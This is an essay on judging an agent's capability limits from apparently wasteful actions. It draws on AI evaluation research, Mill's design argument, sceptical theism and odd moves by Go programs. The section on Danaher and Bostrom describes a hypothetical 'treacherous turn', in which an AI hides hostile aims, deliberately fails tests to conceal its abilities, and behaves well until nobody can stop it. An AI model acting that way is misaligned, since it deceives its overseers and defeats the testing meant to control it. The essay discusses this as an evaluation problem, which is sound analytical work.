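# Inferring an agent's capability limits from its behaviour, including seemingly wasteful actions

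## When wasted effort is evidence of a limit

People often infer what an agent cannot do from what it does. An agent here is anything that acts towards a goal, such as a person, an animal, a chess program, an AI model or a being in a thought experiment. Much of this inference starts from actions that seem wasteful. Suppose an agent runs the same simulation a thousand times, modelling a process step by step each time to learn how it turns out. An observer might conclude that the agent has limited power, because a powerful agent would run the simulation once and keep the answer, or work out the answer without running it at all. People have seriously argued this way about hypothetical beings who simulate whole worlds.

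The conclusion feels immediate, but it rests on four premises:

1. The observer knows the agent's goal. Here, the agent wants to know how the simulated process turns out.
2. The agent values what it spends, in this case time and computation.
3. A cheaper route to the goal exists.
4. The agent is trying to reach that goal and has no other purpose in acting as it does.

If all four hold, the agent presumably could not find the cheaper route, or found it and could not take it.

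The inference fails if any one of its premises is false. If the process involves chance and the agent wants to know how often each outcome occurs, the observer has mistaken the agent's goal, which may require a thousand runs. If the agent has more computing power than it can ever use, runs 2 to 1,000 use up nothing it cares about. If the agent wants an average and no formula or smaller sample gives it accurately enough, there is no shortcut for it to miss. And if the agent also uses the runs to check its hardware for faults, or wants observers to think it slow, it may do all thousand even though it knows the shortcut.

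An action is wasteful if it takes more effort or resources than an available alternative that would serve the agent's supposed goal equally well. The goal is "supposed" because the observer attributes it to the agent. An alternative is "available" if someone with the right knowledge and means could take it. If "available" meant available to this particular agent, calling the action wasteful would rule out the conclusion the observer wants to draw, which is that the agent couldn't take the alternative.

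### Capability and performance

Even if all four premises hold, the observer has seen the agent act on only one occasion, and its performance on that occasion may fall short of its capability. An agent's capability is what it would reliably succeed at if it tried, under stated conditions and with stated resources. Its performance is what it does on a given occasion. For example, a tired mathematician can miss a shortcut one day and find it the next.

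Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in linguistics in the 1960s. A speaker's competence is their underlying knowledge of the language, and performance is what they do with it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives some everyday examples before applying the distinction to machines. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". The same speaker gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because their working memory is limited, even though they know the grammar.

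His example of infants is closer to wasted effort. Babies drop their favourite toys. To an observer who assumes that a baby wants to keep its toy, it may seem that the baby does not know that unsupported things fall. To test this knowledge without relying on the babies' motor skills, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they had the knowledge all along. Poor motor control may be enough to explain the dropped toys.

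Sometimes the failure remains after a constraint is removed. Chimpanzees that grow up near English speakers do not start to speak English, but perhaps only because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never the syntax. Since he failed even without the obvious obstacle, Firestone thinks it safer in this case to conclude that the competence is missing. The method in both cases is to remove the constraint that might be hiding the ability and see whether the failure persists. For the agent that runs a thousand simulations, an observer could make computation scarce and see whether it runs only one.

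Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that performance can overstate competence, as when a student cheats, or understate it, as when a student panics. They say that researchers studying language models mostly overlook the second possibility. Some of their cases of hidden competence fit the four premises. An animal may fail the mirror test, in which it should notice a mark on its own body and try to remove it, because it does not care about the mark. The fourth premise fails in this case because the animal was not trying. Other cases involve resources. A student who cannot do a sum mentally may do it at once with pen and paper, and a language model can go from failing a problem to solving it when it has a larger inference budget, which lets it do more computation before it acts.

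Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating any method unlike the human one as proof that the ability is not real. A model that adds numbers by a procedure no person would use can still add, provided the procedure works on numbers new to the model. An observer who calls a strange, roundabout method wasteful may be making the same mistake.

### Success if the agent tried

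The words "if it tried" in the definition of capability have a history. Since the early twentieth century some philosophers have analysed ability as a conditional: a person is able to do something if, were they to try, they would do it. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapted this to machine-learning models. On their account, a model M is able to do a task φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions B (a prompt, some settings, perhaps tools) in which the following holds reliably across many instances of φ:

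*if the best explanation of M's output is that the output is directed at φ, then M succeeds at φ.*

The account uses explanation in place of trying, so that nobody has to settle whether a model really tries to do anything. Harding and Sharadin offer a rough behavioural test for whether an output counts as an attempt: it should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and only then. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34 by adding, then swapping 23 for 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of" the original two numbers should not. A model told to output 57 whatever the question also gets 23 + 34 right, but it would answer 57 to 24 + 34 as well. Its output is not an attempt at addition, so it isn't evidence for or against the ability to add. An evaluator who follows this account discards such outputs before counting successes.

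This makes it hard for an observer to infer a limit from the thousand runs. They are evidence of one only if the agent was trying to get the answer using little computation. Otherwise, its failure to save computation is no more evidence of a limit than the discarded outputs are.

The account has a known problem that matters here. Suppose training produced a model that would never attempt hate speech, whatever the prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it sounds wrong to say that it can produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin mention a repair from the wider literature, which requires that some action practically available to the agent would bring about the result. This helps, but it leaves open how to describe some cases. An agent with a fixed compulsion to repeat its work might know everything it needs to take a shortcut and still never take it. Whether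 to call that a limit of power or a fact about what the agent wants is partly a question of terminology.

"Reliably" also needs a definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a given task within a fixed computational budget. If the probability is above a lower bound δ, the model counts as able to do the task, which rules out lucky guesses. If it is below a tiny value ε, success is statistically impossible for practical purposes. The model sometimes solves tasks that fall in between. The right value of δ depends on the use, since a 50% success rate might be enough for a burglar but far too low for a surgeon.

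A single wasteful act deserves no more weight as evidence of a limit than a single wrong answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar tasks, and one failed item as too little evidence for a diagnosis. The model may have made a random error, or the question may have been ambiguous.

### Floors, ceilings and three different conclusions

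Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, an agent is able to do something if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. Showing that it is unable therefore requires ruling out every such set. As a result, successes tend to establish a minimum level of capability, but failures do much less to establish a maximum.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that safety tests of AI models can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way of telling whether the testers have elicited a model's best performance. They also say that a success establishes a capability conclusively. This is a little strong, because a model can succeed by luck or by repeating a memorised answer, but tests are still better at setting lower bounds than upper bounds.

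The case against ceilings is strongest when "capability" means success under any conditions. When the conditions are fixed, repeated trials can support a claim such as "with this budget and no outside tools, this agent does not find the shortcut", as long as the agent is trying. This is why the definition of capability mentions stated conditions and resources. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which takes the notion of background conditions from Harding and Sharadin, lists what a tester of an AI system should state: how the tester accesses the system, its configuration settings, its tools, its inference budget and, where relevant, its hardware. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more bluntly that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration if it omits elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, retries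 or further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance.

The agent gets its answer after a thousand simulations, which sets a lower limit on what it can do. The observer hopes to infer an upper limit from how the agent got there. This is unusual evidence for a limit, because the agent has not failed in the ordinary sense.

"Its power is limited" can mean that the agent is not all-powerful, that it is limited at this task, or that it is weaker than we are, and people switch between these meanings without noticing.

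One genuine case of a missed shortcut would show that an agent is not all-powerful, since that takes only a single thing it cannot do, but few agents were thought to be all-powerful anyway. When the four premises hold, they support the more specific conclusion that the agent is limited at this task under these conditions.

It takes much more than wasted effort to show that an agent is weaker than we are. We would have to show that a person in the agent's position, with the same information and no hindsight, would have found the less wasteful route. Even then, the result might not apply to other tasks, since an agent could miss an easy way to save effort and still build simulations that no human could build.

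Such comparisons tend to flatter humans. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring non-humans against an inflated picture of human competence. Even measured human scores reflect performance under particular conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), which tested people on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, warns that its averages describe paid internet workers at a particular rate of pay. Paying only for correct answers, or tightening the time limit, might have changed those averages.

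Some image-recognition networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a "crossword puzzle". The networks have to pick from a fixed list of labels, so they can't answer "some grey bars on a swirl". Firestone describes a fairer comparison, in which Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list. The people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict, so at least part of what looked like a gross failure of vision came from the restricted choice of labels.

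### How strong the evidence is

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we can infer a missing capacity from a failure only if no equally good explanation of the failure is consistent with having the capacity. Its example is a language model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to single letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

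Explanations are rarely exactly as good as each other, though, and Bayes' rule lets an observer say how much better one is. Let "limited" mean that the agent could not find or take the cheaper route, and "capable" that it could. Then

P(limited | waste) = P(waste | limited) × P(limited) ÷ [P(waste | limited) × P(limited) + P(waste | capable) × P(capable)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that limited agents take a seemingly wasteful action 60% of the time and capable agents take it 20% of the time. If an observer starts at even odds and sees the action, the probability that the agent is limited becomes 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. But if capable agents often have other reasons for the action and take it 50% of the time, the probability is only 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.25), or about 55%, which is little more than the 50% the observer started with.

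The limited agents are the same in both cases, so the conclusion changes only because P(waste | capable) does. Each of the four premises affects this probability. A capable agent is more likely to act in the same way if the observer is mistaken about its goal, if it does not value the resources, if the shortcut does not exist, or if the action serves a second purpose. An observer who considers only how well a limit would explain the waste will miss these possibilities.

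The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If the observer had good reason beforehand to put only a 10% chance on the agent being limited, the first set of figures raises that to 25%, so the agent is still probably capable. Waste can also be evidence against a limit, because a thousand runs take resources that a limited agent might not have. If capable agents act this way 60% of the time and limited ones 20%, then at even odds the waste lowers the probability of a limit from 50% to 25%.

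Repeated wasteful acts add little evidence of a limit when they share a cause. A thousand runs that follow from one decision to repeat count as one piece of evidence. Ten separate wasteful acts on different tasks could in principle add up. In the weaker case, each multiplies the odds that the agent is limited by 1.2, so ten would raise the probability from 50% to about 86%. But this calculation assumes that the acts are independent once the observer knows whether the agent is limited. If all ten serve a single hidden purpose, the observer learns little more from them than from the first.

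In real cases, the natural source for the percentages is other agents whose capabilities are already known. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried this with AI models. The researchers took test questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly, and looked only at newer models' correct answers to them, so their scores could not distinguish them. A language model compared the written records of how pairs of models had reached their answers. The researchers used these comparisons and the known abilities of earlier models to predict how the newer ones would do on harder questions. Across 16 newer models and four fields, the average squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for guessing the earlier models' average.

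So how an agent succeeds carries information about what else it can do. Crude measures of how it succeeded were much less useful. Predictions from features such as the length and prose style of the record had an error of 0.86, and across the four fields combined they were not statistically significantly better than guessing. The amount of effort alone, which is all the observer of the thousand simulations has to go on, looks like weak evidence.

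The method broke down badly in early 2025, when the sample first included reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. Predictions calibrated on models from late 2024 greatly underestimated their mathematical ability. The squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models, against 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same months. Hiding the long working from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37, so the extra text was at most part of the problem. An observer who meets an agent unlike any seen before has no comparable record to calibrate on, so choosing between 20% and 50% in the invented example is mostly a guess.

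## Mill's argument that a designer who needs means is not all-powerful

If the world has a designer, there is no track record for judging its power. Nobody knows of a second world-designer to compare it with, so all the evidence has to come from the work itself. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill tried to draw conclusions from that evidence in "Theism", an essay from 1868–1870 that appeared after his death. Its subject is natural theology, the attempt to learn about God from nature without relying on revelation. Mill, in *Three Essays on Religion* (1874), thinks that organs such as the eye make an intelligent creator probable, though he adds that natural selection, if true, would greatly weaken the evidence. He then asks what sort of being the evidence points to, and argues that it is not an all-powerful one:

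1. Design is the adapting of means to an end.
2. An agent has a reason to use means only if they can do something that its own direct action cannot.
3. An all-powerful being can get any end directly, just by willing it.
4. So an all-powerful being has no reason to use means.
5. Signs of design in nature are therefore evidence that the designer is not all-powerful.

Mill illustrates step 2 by pointing out that people do not use machinery to move their arms, and that anyone who did would have to be paralysed. He thinks that choosing means skilfully is even stronger evidence of a limit than merely using them. An engineer's choice of steel over wood takes skill because steel is stronger regardless of the engineer's will. If the engineer's will gave each material its strength, the choice would take no skill. Mill therefore counts each sign of design as "so much evidence against the Omnipotence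 of the Designer", and the more ingenious the eye looks, the stronger that evidence is.

Mill also finds some support for this in nature, which shows signs that someone arranged matter and force, but none that the same being created them or could change their properties. A designer who had to work with given materials would need just the kind of skill that living things display.

An eye is wasteful only in comparison with willing creatures to see, which an all-powerful being could do by definition. Of the four premises behind inferences from waste, the existence of a less wasteful route is often hard to establish, but here it follows almost directly from the definition. The premise that the agent values the resources it uses becomes harder to defend, because an all-powerful being is short of nothing. Mill can therefore object only that the means are unnecessary, and an agent with unlimited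 resources might do unnecessary things for quite slight reasons.

### Why an all-powerful being might still use means

Paley had already asked in *Natural Theology* (1802) why an omnipotent God would make mechanisms, in the same chapter that compares the eye with a telescope. Mill considers two answers. One is that God used contrivances so that people would recognise his hand in them. Mill replies that God could simply have willed people to know, and if he wanted to leave them in some doubt, he could have willed exactly that much doubt. The other answer is that God has wise reasons unknown to us. Mill replies that such a reason would have to be some better object for which God gave up another, and that only a limited being has to make that choice, because "Omnipotence could have made the objects compatible."

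Most of the argument depends on that sentence, and whether it is true depends on what omnipotence means. *Mr. Mill's Essays on Religion* (1874), a review in The Spectator, objected that omnipotence can only be the power to do anything that is not self-contradictory, and that some aims are incompatible for any power. Its example was the joy that grows out of suffering, which could not exist without suffering. *Divine contrivance* (2017), a post on the Christian blog Triablogue, gives a clearer example: nobody can forgive a sin unless someone has sinned. Mill could reply that omnipotence extends to contradictions, and he does write of a being "not restricted by conditions of possibility". But then he would have shown only that the designer cannot do the logically impossible, which the reviewer had already granted.

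So the argument fails for any end that has the process as a logical part. Forgiveness is such an end, but sight, Mill's main example, probably is not. A commenter on the Triablogue post argued that sight does qualify, because if God wants creatures to explore their surroundings through predictable experiences, something must link the surroundings to the experiences in a regular way, and even extrasensory perception would need rules. This is a reason to expect regularity, but it gives little reason to expect a lens and a retina, and Mill found his evidence of skill in intricate parts like these.

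A designer might also value the means for themselves. Triablogue compares Mill's efficient God to someone who reads a plot summary when they could watch the play. People also knit jumpers that they could buy more cheaply, so step 2 is not true in general. An observer who calls the knitting wasteful has mistaken the goal. The inside of a liver is harder to explain this way. The blog says that God does not need the process, which exists for the creatures who experience it, but for most of the history of life no creature knew how its own organs worked. A designer who simply liked machinery would fit the evidence better, though Mill's opponents probably did not want to defend such a God.

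Another possibility is that the designer cares more about simple general laws than about achieving its ends directly. This reply can draw on Mill's own argument, earlier in "Theism", that the only god consistent with science is one who governs by invariable laws. Mill also mentions Leibniz's protest against likening God to a clockmaker whose clock stops unless he keeps a hand in the works. Once a designer has settled on fixed laws of optics and chemistry, a creature that sees may need something like an eye, however powerful the designer is. Mill would presumably answer that the designer chose the laws too, and could have chosen ones that made seeing easy. But even an all-powerful designer cannot make an exception to a law that has no exceptions, so the reply still works if simple, unbroken laws are valuable enough. They might be, partly because creatures can learn and plan only in a regular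 world.

Step 4 is therefore too strong. The use of means does not prove that a designer is limited, because an all-powerful designer could have reasons of these kinds for using them. It can still be evidence of a limit, since a limited designer has to use means and an all-powerful one would do so only if it had some such preference. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely an all-powerful designer is to have such a preference, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate that.

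### How limited the designer would be

If Mill's argument succeeds, it rules out omnipotence but no lesser degree of power. The designer could still be anything from a being that can do everything except one thing to a child with a bucket and spade. All of these agents would use means, so their use is equally probable whichever one is responsible, and observing it doesn't help us work out how powerful the designer is.

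Mill concludes that the designer's power must "surpass all human estimate" but has limits, whose nature and source "we cannot even conjecture". The designer must at least be able to make living bodies, but Mill thinks this may require surprisingly little knowledge. Humans already understand some laws of nature well. If they understood the laws of life only a little better than these, and had as much control over organic matter as they have over some inorganic materials, they might make organisms as wonderful as the existing ones. Skill at building something also doesn't imply much foresight about what will later interfere with it.

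Despite his disclaimer, Mill considers three possible sources of the limit, which are a rival intelligence such as the Devil, materials that are hard to work with, and the designer's own lack of knowledge or skill. He rejects the rival because the processes that destroy living things also keep them going. Oxidation, for example, decays bodies, but no animal could live for a minute without it. The failures in nature also look to him like accidents or wear, with no sign of intent. He cannot decide between the other two explanations. Perhaps the human body could have lasted longer and broken down less often, but the body we have would be the same whether the materials prevented this or the designer did not know how to achieve it.

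Mill also becomes more cautious about judging apparent flaws once he supposes that the creator is limited. Such a creator would still know more than we do, so we could not tell what greater good it would have had to sacrifice to remove a particular flaw. An observer who infers that a designer has limits may therefore still find them hard to measure.

### From seeing no point to there being no point

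Mill starts from things that seem to have a clear purpose, whereas the American philosopher William Rowe started from things that seem to have none. His best-known case, from 1979, is a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* sets out the reasoning. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would permit suffering only if this was necessary for some outweighing good or to prevent something worse. We can find no such good in the fawn's case, however hard we think. The suffering did not result from the fawn's own free choices or improve its character. So there probably was no such good, and God probably does not exist. Mill could keep his designer by giving up its omnipotence, but Rowe could not, because the God he was arguing against is omnipotent by definition.

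The central step goes from "we can't see a point" to "there isn't one". Philosophers call this a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see. Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, proposed a condition that such inferences must meet. In simplified form, an observer who doesn't see something may conclude from this that it is absent only if it is reasonable to think that they would probably have seen it had it been there.

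The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a doctor who drops a needle, picks it up, looks at it and announces that it has no germs on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of contamination is 50%. A clean needle looks clean to the naked eye, but so does a contaminated one, so the doctor's glance leaves the chance at 50%. Now suppose the doctor uses a microscope that would reveal the germs 95% of the time if they were there. If the doctor again sees none, the chance of contamination falls to

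0.5 × 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%.

The doctor sees no germs either way. The second observation is worth more only because germs would probably have shown up under the microscope.

One objection is that the condition rules out ordinary induction. If a child has slept at nap time every day for three months, a parent can reasonably infer that the child is asleep today. Yet the record of the past three months would be the same if the child were awake today. This kind of counterexample comes from Justin McBrayer. In *Foundations of skeptical theism*, Wykstra and Perrine defend the condition by stating it as a conditional probability, so that the chance of having this evidence if the belief is false must be below 50%. They also restrict it to evidence strong enough to move someone from no opinion to belief.

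The restriction matters because evidence that fails the condition can still change how likely a claim is. A microscope that misses the germs 60% of the time fails the condition, but seeing no germs through it would still lower the chance of contamination from 50% to about 38%. Similarly, an unsuccessful search for the point of an action may be weak evidence that the action has none, even when it doesn't justify believing so.

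Mill had used much the same test in "Theism". He thinks the lack of good evidence for witchcraft is conclusive, because witchcraft would happen on earth, where people would have found evidence of it, but that the lack of evidence that souls survive death proves much less, because they might exist somewhere we cannot look.

Wykstra thinks that if some good justified the fawn's suffering, we would not be able to see it. He compares us to infants trying to assess their parents' plans. The more intelligent the parents are, the further ahead they can plan and the less of the plan the infant can follow. Sceptical theism is the view that we should not expect to see God's reasons, and that this undercuts arguments like Rowe's. Someone can hold this view without believing in God. The same reasoning also applies when we know the agent's goal, since a chess novice knows that a grandmaster wants to win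 without seeing how each move helps.

Mill would have objected to the comparison with parents. A parent takes a child for a painful injection because no painless alternative is available, but an all-powerful being never lacks alternatives. The sceptical theist therefore has to suppose that the unseen goods logically require God to permit the suffering, as forgiveness requires sin. This repeats the dispute between Mill and The Spectator, except that nobody can name the goods in this case.

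Rowe also argued by induction that since none of the goods we know of would justify the fawn's suffering, probably no good would. Michael Bergmann, another sceptical theist, replied that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all goods. Similarly, a gardener who has grown only habaneros should not generalise about all hot peppers. Rowe also argued that a loving God would at least explain the suffering or comfort those who suffer. Sceptical theists answer that God's silence might also serve some unseen good.

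More examples of apparently pointless suffering may not help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that each new example counts against the same version of theism, the one on which God makes his reasons plain, so further examples add nothing once that version has been refuted. Similarly, one sunrise is enough to refute the theory that the earth goes round the sun with one side always facing it, and a thousand more would not count against the theory that the earth also spins.

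### How far the doubt spreads

The main objection to sceptical theism is that its doubt is hard to limit to questions about suffering. If our failure to see a reason for the fawn's suffering is weak evidence about whether God has one, then our failure to see a reason for God to deceive us is equally weak evidence. For all we know, God has made a young earth look old, or has promised people an afterlife that does not exist. The doubt also affects how to act, since someone who finds a badly injured child would have to wonder whether the suffering serves a hidden good that calling an ambulance would prevent.

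One answer from sceptical theists is Bergmann's argument that people can know facts about the world without first ruling out that God is deceiving them. A geologist, for example, can date rocks without first establishing that God is honest. The argument gives less support to belief in an afterlife, since many believers think that God's word is the only evidence for it.

As for the injured child, some sceptical theists say that the good may come from God's permitting suffering rather than from the suffering itself. A parent might let a child neglect homework to teach responsibility, although the bad mark does no good in itself. On this view a passer-by has every reason to help. Others say that God has commanded people to help, but critics reply that a sceptical theist cannot know what God has commanded. Still others accept the doubt about overall value and say that everyone shares it, because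 nobody can trace all the consequences of an act.

These answers work best for beliefs that do not depend on guessing what God would do. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) reports an argument by the philosopher Lovering that every argument for God's existence depends on such a guess, so a consistent sceptical theist would have to give them all up. Mill's argument is vulnerable in the same way, because it assumes that an all-powerful being would not bother with means. Someone who thinks such a being's choices are unpredictable has no reason to accept that. Inferring a minimum for the designer's power is safer, because if someone made the eye, that being was able to make it, whatever the reason.

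### Danaher's comparison with distrust of AI

Danaher, a lecturer in law, finds the same pattern of reasoning in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. Critics of such arguments suggest keeping the machine in a closed test environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. Bostrom replies that there could be what he calls a treacherous turn, in which a hostile machine that understood its situation would behave well while it was weak and reveal its aims only when nobody could stop it. It might also fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities.

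Danaher argues that in both debates, one side appeals to a mind far beyond the observer's to block the step from how things seem to how they are. Sceptical theists say we can't conclude from evil seeming pointless that it is, and Bostrom says we can't conclude from an AI's apparently good behaviour that its aims are good. Danaher doubts that Bostrom would accept any number of test results as proof of safety. Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several safety proposals and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly. He imagines an AI that lets its programmers shut it down because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals.

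Danaher thinks this doubt also extends to machines that already exist. If a machine can hide its intelligence, then IBM's quiz-playing program Watson or Google's self-driving car may be doing so now. He sees two ways to respond. One is to treat this result as absurd and revise the idea of the treacherous turn, since the doubt resembles Hume's about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, confined to machines, and engineers have done well so far by trusting their tests. The other is to accept the result and worry more than Bostrom does, to the point of stopping all AI research.

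Defenders of AI research may reply that it also brings great benefits. Danaher answers that anyone who takes the treacherous turn seriously can't be sure that short-term benefits will be good in the long run. He does not choose between the two responses, though he notes a difference between God and AI that favours the more worried one. If God made everything, everything is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas testers see an AI only in an artificial setting. He thinks the debate needs to settle how likely a scenario must be before people should act on it.

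Wykstra's condition gives a way to avoid both extremes. Good behaviour in a test is evidence of good aims to the extent that a hostile machine would probably have behaved badly in it. A program with no idea that it is being tested has no reason to fake good behaviour, so people could take deception seriously without suspecting Watson. The same results are much weaker evidence about a machine that can recognise a test and plan around it. Testers can at least look for that ability in a machine, which nobody can do with a designer of the world. A clever enough machine might hide the ability, but it would first have to think of doing so, and Bostrom allows that there may be a brief moment when a machine has just had the idea of deceiving people and has not yet hidden the evidence. Danaher complained in 2015 that nobody had been watching for such a moment.

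## Odd moves by Go and chess programs

Board games remove most of the guesswork that troubled Mill and Rowe. Programmers specify a game program's goal, so nobody has to infer it, and thousands of games against known opponents measure the program's strength. An observer can also estimate roughly how far ahead it searches from its moves. In some endgames a computer can work out the best move with certainty, so an observer can check whether a better move existed. Board games are therefore a good place to test whether odd moves are evidence of weakness.

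The best-known odd moves come from AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 lines by 19, and each tries to control more of it. A player captures stones by surrounding them. White moves second and gets bonus points in return, typically 7.5, so there are no ties and the smallest win is by half a point.

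When AlphaGo was ahead, it often made moves that gave up points. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2020) cites moves 210 and 214 of one game as examples. A human player who did this would look careless or unable to count the score.

### Why AlphaGo gave away points

AlphaGo's training rewarded it for winning and took no account of the margin. Suppose it has to choose between two moves, with invented numbers. Move A wins by 20 points with 90% probability, and move B wins by half a point with 97% probability. To keep things simple, suppose that every loss is by half a point. The expected margins are

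A: 0.90 × 20 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 17.95 points

B: 0.97 × 0.5 − 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.47 points

A loses 10 games in 100 and B loses only 3, but B scores over 17 fewer points on average. A player who only wants to win should therefore choose B, while one who wants points should choose A. B would look wasteful to someone who thinks AlphaGo is trying to win by a lot, but it isn't, because AlphaGo's goal is only to win.

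In this example the program gives up points for some safety, but often it gives them up for no gain. Once a game is nearly decided, a good move and a slack one may both win almost every time, so a program that chooses moves only by their chance of winning has little basis for choosing the good one.

AlphaGo also made a different kind of odd move, giving up points early for a later advantage. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Hui, 2017) describes a game in which it played six stones along the second line from the edge, where a Go saying holds that there is only defeat. The stones earned only four points of territory and made the opponent stronger, but they also kept the opponent's stones apart, which AlphaGo slowly turned into a winning advantage. A professional who called these moves a mistake would have misjudged their value, whereas one who complained about the slack endgame moves would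 have been right that they lost points but wrong to assume that AlphaGo was trying to maximise its score.

### What happened when programs were rewarded for points

If AlphaGo gave away points because its objective didn't reward them, a similar program whose objective does reward them should keep them, even if it is no stronger.

KataGo, a free program by David Wu, gets some reward for points. According to Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and a final lead of x points adds

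c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) ÷ b)

Here b is the width of the board, x₀ is the final lead the program currently expects, and c sets how much points matter. Wu set c to 0.5 at first and to 0.4 after two days of training. The arctan curve is steep near the expected result and flattens out far from it, so it rewards KataGo for picking up easy points but adds little reward for gambling on an enormous win. Wu wanted the program to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap.

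With c at 0.4, a 19-line board and an expected lead of 10 points, the formula gives move A in the example about 0.80 for its chance of winning plus 0.10 for points, a total of 0.90. Move B gets 0.94 for its chance of winning minus 0.12 for points, a total of 0.82. So KataGo would choose A where AlphaGo would choose B, even if both programs predicted exactly the same outcomes for each move.

KataGo differs from AlphaGo in many other ways, so SAI is a cleaner test. This program, by a group of Italian researchers, plays on a small board of 9 lines by 9. Most programs of this type estimate a single chance of winning. SAI estimates the player's lead on the board, α, and a number β for how certain that lead is. If the player also gets x bonus points, then

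P(win) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

The formula shows why a program that is far ahead can be careless. With β = 1, a 10-point lead gives it a 99.995% chance of winning. If it gives away three of those points, its chance is still 99.91%, and a difference that small can easily be smaller than the error in the program's own estimates. In a level game, giving away three points cuts the chance of winning from 50% to about 5%.

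Morandin and colleagues used this to make SAI play for points without retraining it. At the most extreme setting, the program evaluates every position as though its opponent had received enough bonus points to make the game level. It therefore keeps trying to gain points even when it is ahead.

*SAI* (2019), an extended version of the paper, reports that SAI's strong networks normally won by an average of 7.5 points when playing White against a much weaker opponent. At the extreme setting the margin grew by as much as 23.7 points, and the networks lost very little strength. Morandin and colleagues also report a human evaluation in which SAI made fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero, an open-source program built like AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero.

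The first result is more informative because the networks had not changed, so they had been able to keep the points all along.

When SAI's strong networks played against themselves, the side that aimed for a high score won much less often. The group's earlier paper, *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), explains why a reward based only on the margin would make a program weaker. A move that wins by 20 points 60% of the time can have a much higher expected margin than a safer move with a smaller margin, but a player who chooses it loses 40 games in 100.

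The 97% in the example is AlphaGo's own estimate, so its slack moves may still have been slightly worse than it calculated. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a discussion on the Go forum Life in 19x19, one player suggests that extra points protect against the program's blind spots and may be worth more than the tiny loss in estimated winning probability. That worry is sensible if the blind spots are large, and some turned out to be very large.

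### Perfect play and real mistakes

Some chess moves look pointless even though they are provably the best available. The proof can come from a tablebase, which lists every position with only a few pieces left and its result under perfect play. Programmers build a tablebase by working backwards from the positions in which one side is checkmated. They find all the positions from which a player can force one of those, then repeat the process until they find no more.

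The computer scientist Lewis Stiller found a famous example, a 262-move win with king, rook and knight against king and two knights. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through it and concluded that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. The pieces seem to wander for most of the game, but none of the moves is wasted, because no other way of playing forces checkmate sooner against the best defence.

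Some endgame tables minimise the number of moves until the next capture or pawn move, because chess allows a draw after fifty moves without either. A program that follows such a table may give away a piece for no visible reason, as long as it still wins. An observer who assumes a different goal, such as the fastest checkmate, may mistake this perfect play for a blunder.

Exact solutions can also show that an odd move was a real mistake. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo on Go endgame puzzles that another program can solve exactly. In each of the original puzzles, White moves first and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly. White has no points to spare, so a move that gives up points loses the game, and KataGo's goal cannot explain it.

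On the 22 original puzzles, KataGo's strong network found a correct move 58% of the time without search, and 74% of the time when it searched 100 positions before moving. It did better on easier positions. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of one set of matches against the exact solver and in all of another set. More search did not always help. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. In another, it never found the only winning move, even after examining more than 200,000 positions, and it rated every move as more likely to lose than to win.

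KataGo showed a milder version of AlphaGo's habit in the same experiments. In one set of positions, the strong network always chose a move that kept the best result, but only 73% of its choices were the strongest by a stricter measure of how much each move improves the position. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and doesn't learn small differences between winning moves. So the same program made some imperfect moves that didn't affect the result and others that lost the game, and an observer without the solver would have struggled to tell them apart.

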